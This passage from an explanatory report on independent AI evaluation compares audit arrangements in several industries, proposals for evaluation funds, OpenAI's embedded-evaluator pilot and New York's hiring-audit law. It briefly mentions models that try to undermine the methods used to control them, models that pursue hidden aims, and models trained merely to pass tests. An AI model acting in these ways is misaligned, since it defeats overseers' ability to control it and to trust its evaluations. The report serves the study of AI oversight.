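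US banks often evaluate their models in-house. In guidance issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator asked for "effective challenge" of a bank's models by people who neither built them nor had a stake in the result. These people could be employees if they had the skill to find faults, the authority to get them fixed and pay that did not discourage criticism. Banks also had to validate the models they bought, partly by comparing the predictions with their own results. A distributor could likewise compare a model's predictions with its repair records, though a small one may have nobody on staff who is both qualified and uninvolved.

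Aircraft certification shows how an internal examiner can fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected employees of manufacturers do much of its certification work. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor. A House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known of important safety concerns and had not passed them on. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

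The practical case for delegation is that the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA could not hire enough people to replace them. Congress partly accepted this argument in its 2020 reform, which kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over the employees who exercise it. A utility regulator without AI specialists will also be tempted to rely on the developer's staff. It could let them run the tests but decide for itself, or have an outsider decide, which hazards matter and whether the results are good enough.

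Kalkar and colleagues describe two further arrangements from financial regulation. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can require a firm to be reviewed by an outside expert, called a skilled person. Either the regulator or the firm appoints the expert, and the firm pays. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the work of the firms that audit listed companies. Compulsory fees fund the board, but each company still hires its own auditor.

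| Arrangement | Who examines | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | A separate person, department or organisation | Usually the developer | Usually the developer |
| US bank models | Staff or outsiders who did not build the model | The bank | The bank |
| US aircraft certification | Partly the manufacturer's own employees | The manufacturer, with more FAA control since 2020 | The manufacturer |
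| FCA skilled person | An outside expert | The regulator or the firm | The firm |
| US company audits | An audit firm that the PCAOB inspects | The company | The company |
| Gujarat since 2015 | A certified auditor | Software, at random | The plant, at a fixed price |

In every row, the organisation being examined pays, except for the public cost of supervision. The examiner's independence seems to depend more on whether that organisation can also choose the examiner, and on whether anyone checks the examiner's work.

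### Pooled funds and a clearinghouse

Two proposals from 2026 would take the choice of evaluator away from AI companies. Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes companies pay into a common fund in advance. A fund administrator, which neither companies nor evaluators would help govern, would then select and pay an evaluator for each job. Evaluators would bid by submitting a test plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among bids that were technically good enough. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it could not pick a replacement.

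They would reserve part of the fund for repeating evaluations and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block that work. This would give AI evaluation something like Gujarat's rechecks. A separate body would decide who qualifies as an evaluator. It would also review a random selection of evaluations, along with those that involve high stakes or draw credible complaints.

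The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. The paper argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, so private auditors under public oversight would be better placed to do the technical work. Industry would fund the system through optional fees.

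The optional fee makes the clearinghouse easier to start, but it lets a developer that expects to do badly stay out. That would matter less if large customers or insurers insisted on an audit from the clearinghouse. Kalkar and colleagues' compulsory fund would stop developers from opting out, but it needs a law, and most of the bodies it relies on do not exist yet. The researchers suggest fees on a sliding scale, which would help a small supplier of outage forecasts.

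Even a well-funded evaluator can examine the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The Illinois audits cover only catastrophic risk, and changing who chooses and pays the evaluator would not widen that scope.

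Without waiting for a national scheme, several distributors could pay into a shared fund and let their regulator assign an evaluator to each model any of them planned to buy. They would also avoid paying repeatedly for the same basic tests, though each would still need tests on its own network.

### Developers' offers to host evaluators

AI companies have offered evaluators access but still choose who the evaluators are. In September 2026, under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to have independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's promise led to its arrangement with METR. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

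The published terms give evaluators narrower access than an employee has. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI under "scoped rules of access". The team will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them or their successors. Transluce will have six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

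NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the pilot with the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge of 12 September, but welcomes it because the work is valuable, the partners are credible, and nobody forced OpenAI to do it. OpenAI presents the pilot as meeting its commitments under a voluntary accord with the White House, which Mowshowitz thinks may well be true.

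A phased start is reasonable for a company with secrets to protect, and a short pilot can reveal practical problems before a longer arrangement begins. The terms also let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which is a useful protection. But OpenAI chose the four organisations, agreed the scope with them, and can decide whether to continue. Kalkar and colleagues worry that, as such arrangements become normal, independent evaluation will come to serve mainly the developers. The same could happen at a utility that learned about a model only from evaluators the supplier had invited.

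### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company depend on employees who will talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact for its independent inquiry.

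OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune, which published Forlini's report, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. The company said publicly that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It has not published the details.

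The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their joint letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, and denies that the three leaked concerns about monitoring to the press.

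Outsiders cannot settle this on the public evidence. A company may have a good reason to keep the details of a personnel case private, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing valuable safety work. The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or limiting auditors' access. The November pilot includes METR, so OpenAI did not end that work, but critics of the pilot's limits would say the fear about access was at least partly justified.

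Whoever is right, the dispute could make other employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator. An engineer at the storm-outage supplier who knows that the training data contained no ice storms needs to be sure they are allowed to say so. The distributor's contract could list the topics that staff may discuss with the evaluator and require someone outside the engineer's management to review any discipline that follows. OpenAI's pilot has protocols for discussions with employees and for resolving disputes.

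### Whether mandates are premature

Leading AI companies and the Trump administration have backed voluntary evaluation through the accord that OpenAI cites. There is a reasonable case for waiting before making evaluation compulsory. Methods for testing AI are immature, few people are qualified to use them, and no settled standards exist for judging evaluators. A law passed now could lock in poor tests, and developers would then train their models to pass them. It could also create a market for cheap certificates, as Gujarat's original law did. Small suppliers would find the cost harder to bear than large ones.

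Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that much of the knowledge and many of the institutions needed for evaluation do not yet exist. But they would start by checking what can already be verified, such as an evaluator's expertise, quality controls and conflicts of interest, and require validated methods as those appear. They would also limit compulsory evaluation to uses where the potential harm justifies it. The Federation of American Scientists would use its clearinghouse to support new auditing firms, which answers the complaint that there are too few.

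The argument that evaluation methods are immature is much stronger for some systems than for others. Nobody has a reliable test for whether a frontier model will pursue hidden aims, but a distributor can already compare a model's storm predictions with completed repairs in each district, using methods statisticians have understood for decades. It would be odd to delay that check because a harder problem remains unsolved. Voluntary evaluation, meanwhile, mostly covers companies willing to be examined.

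### New York City's hiring-audit law

New York City's experience supports both sides. A 2021 law, Local Law 144, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test those tools each year for bias by race and sex. Employers must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

In early 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues published a study in which 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices to candidates from 13. The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law, which covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no published audit might be ignoring the law, might use no such tool, or might have decided that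 its recruiters still had enough discretion. Outsiders cannot tell which of these is true, a situation the researchers called "null compliance".

New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city agency had received only two complaints about such tools in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations.

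Relying on complaints has the same problem as relying on residents' reports of storm damage. Job applicants who don't know that software rejected them will not complain, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply. Gujarat's random rechecks did not depend on anyone noticing a problem.

The Center for Democracy and Technology points to evidence that the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The law also sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. A similar law for utilities could easily miss the repair-ranking model, since the distributor would say that a dispatcher makes the final decision. A better rule would cover any model that affects the order of repairs, and would have the regulator keep a list of these models and choose some for rechecking.

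### Being trusted and deserving trust

People's trust in an evaluation may not match its reliability. The Gujarat figures show how much reliability can differ between two audit systems, even when a reader could not tell from a report which system had produced it. Under the old system, auditors reported about 84% of readings as compliant, but rechecks found that only about 56% were. If auditors correctly reported every compliant reading, a reader who believed a report of compliance would have been right about two thirds of the time. Under the new system, the figures were about 67% and 61%, so the reader would have been right about 92% of the time.

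Experiments suggest that the public responds to certification labels, though not always. In a 2023 study, Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. They found that a certification label increased both trust in AI and willingness to use it, in low-stakes and high-stakes situations. Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues found in 2024 that trust seals generally made no difference, except among participants who trusted the issuing organisation. Participants in both studies considered hypothetical uses of AI. The studies measured whether a label persuades people, and a lenient evaluator's label might do that as well as a strict evaluator's.

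Experts are fairly optimistic that outside audits would reduce risk. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 specialists about 27 safety measures and four kinds of risk, including disruption of critical sectors and harmful bias. Depending on the risk, 62% to 87% agreed that third-party audits before deployment would be effective, and 98% thought such audits were technically feasible. Agreement that incident reporting would be effective was slightly higher, at 70% to 91%.

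The experts in the survey were asked to assume that each measure would be legally required, well executed and overseen by competent regulators. Gujarat's old system and New York's law were both legal requirements, but neither met the other two conditions. The sample was also unbalanced, with about 40% of the experts working in academia, 40% in non-profit organisations and only 8%, or six people, in industry. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation of AI.

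Polls show strong public support for outside checks in principle. In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll cited by Kalkar and colleagues, 86% of Americans favoured compulsory "independent safety standards" for AI developers, even if these slowed development. In a 2025 Fathom poll, 67% had a positive impression of independent verification organisations and 70% considered them an important first step. Fathom promotes these organisations, so its choice of questions deserves more suspicion than Quinnipiac's. Few respondents would have heard of such organisations before, so they may have based their impression on the poll's description.

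People can support independent evaluation without trusting a particular result. A resident of the tenth district might favour independent testing and still doubt a report that the storm-outage model is fair, especially after a four-day outage. The distributor could help that resident judge the report by publishing who chose and paid the evaluator, how many of its findings someone else rechecked, and how long each district waited for power after the last storm.
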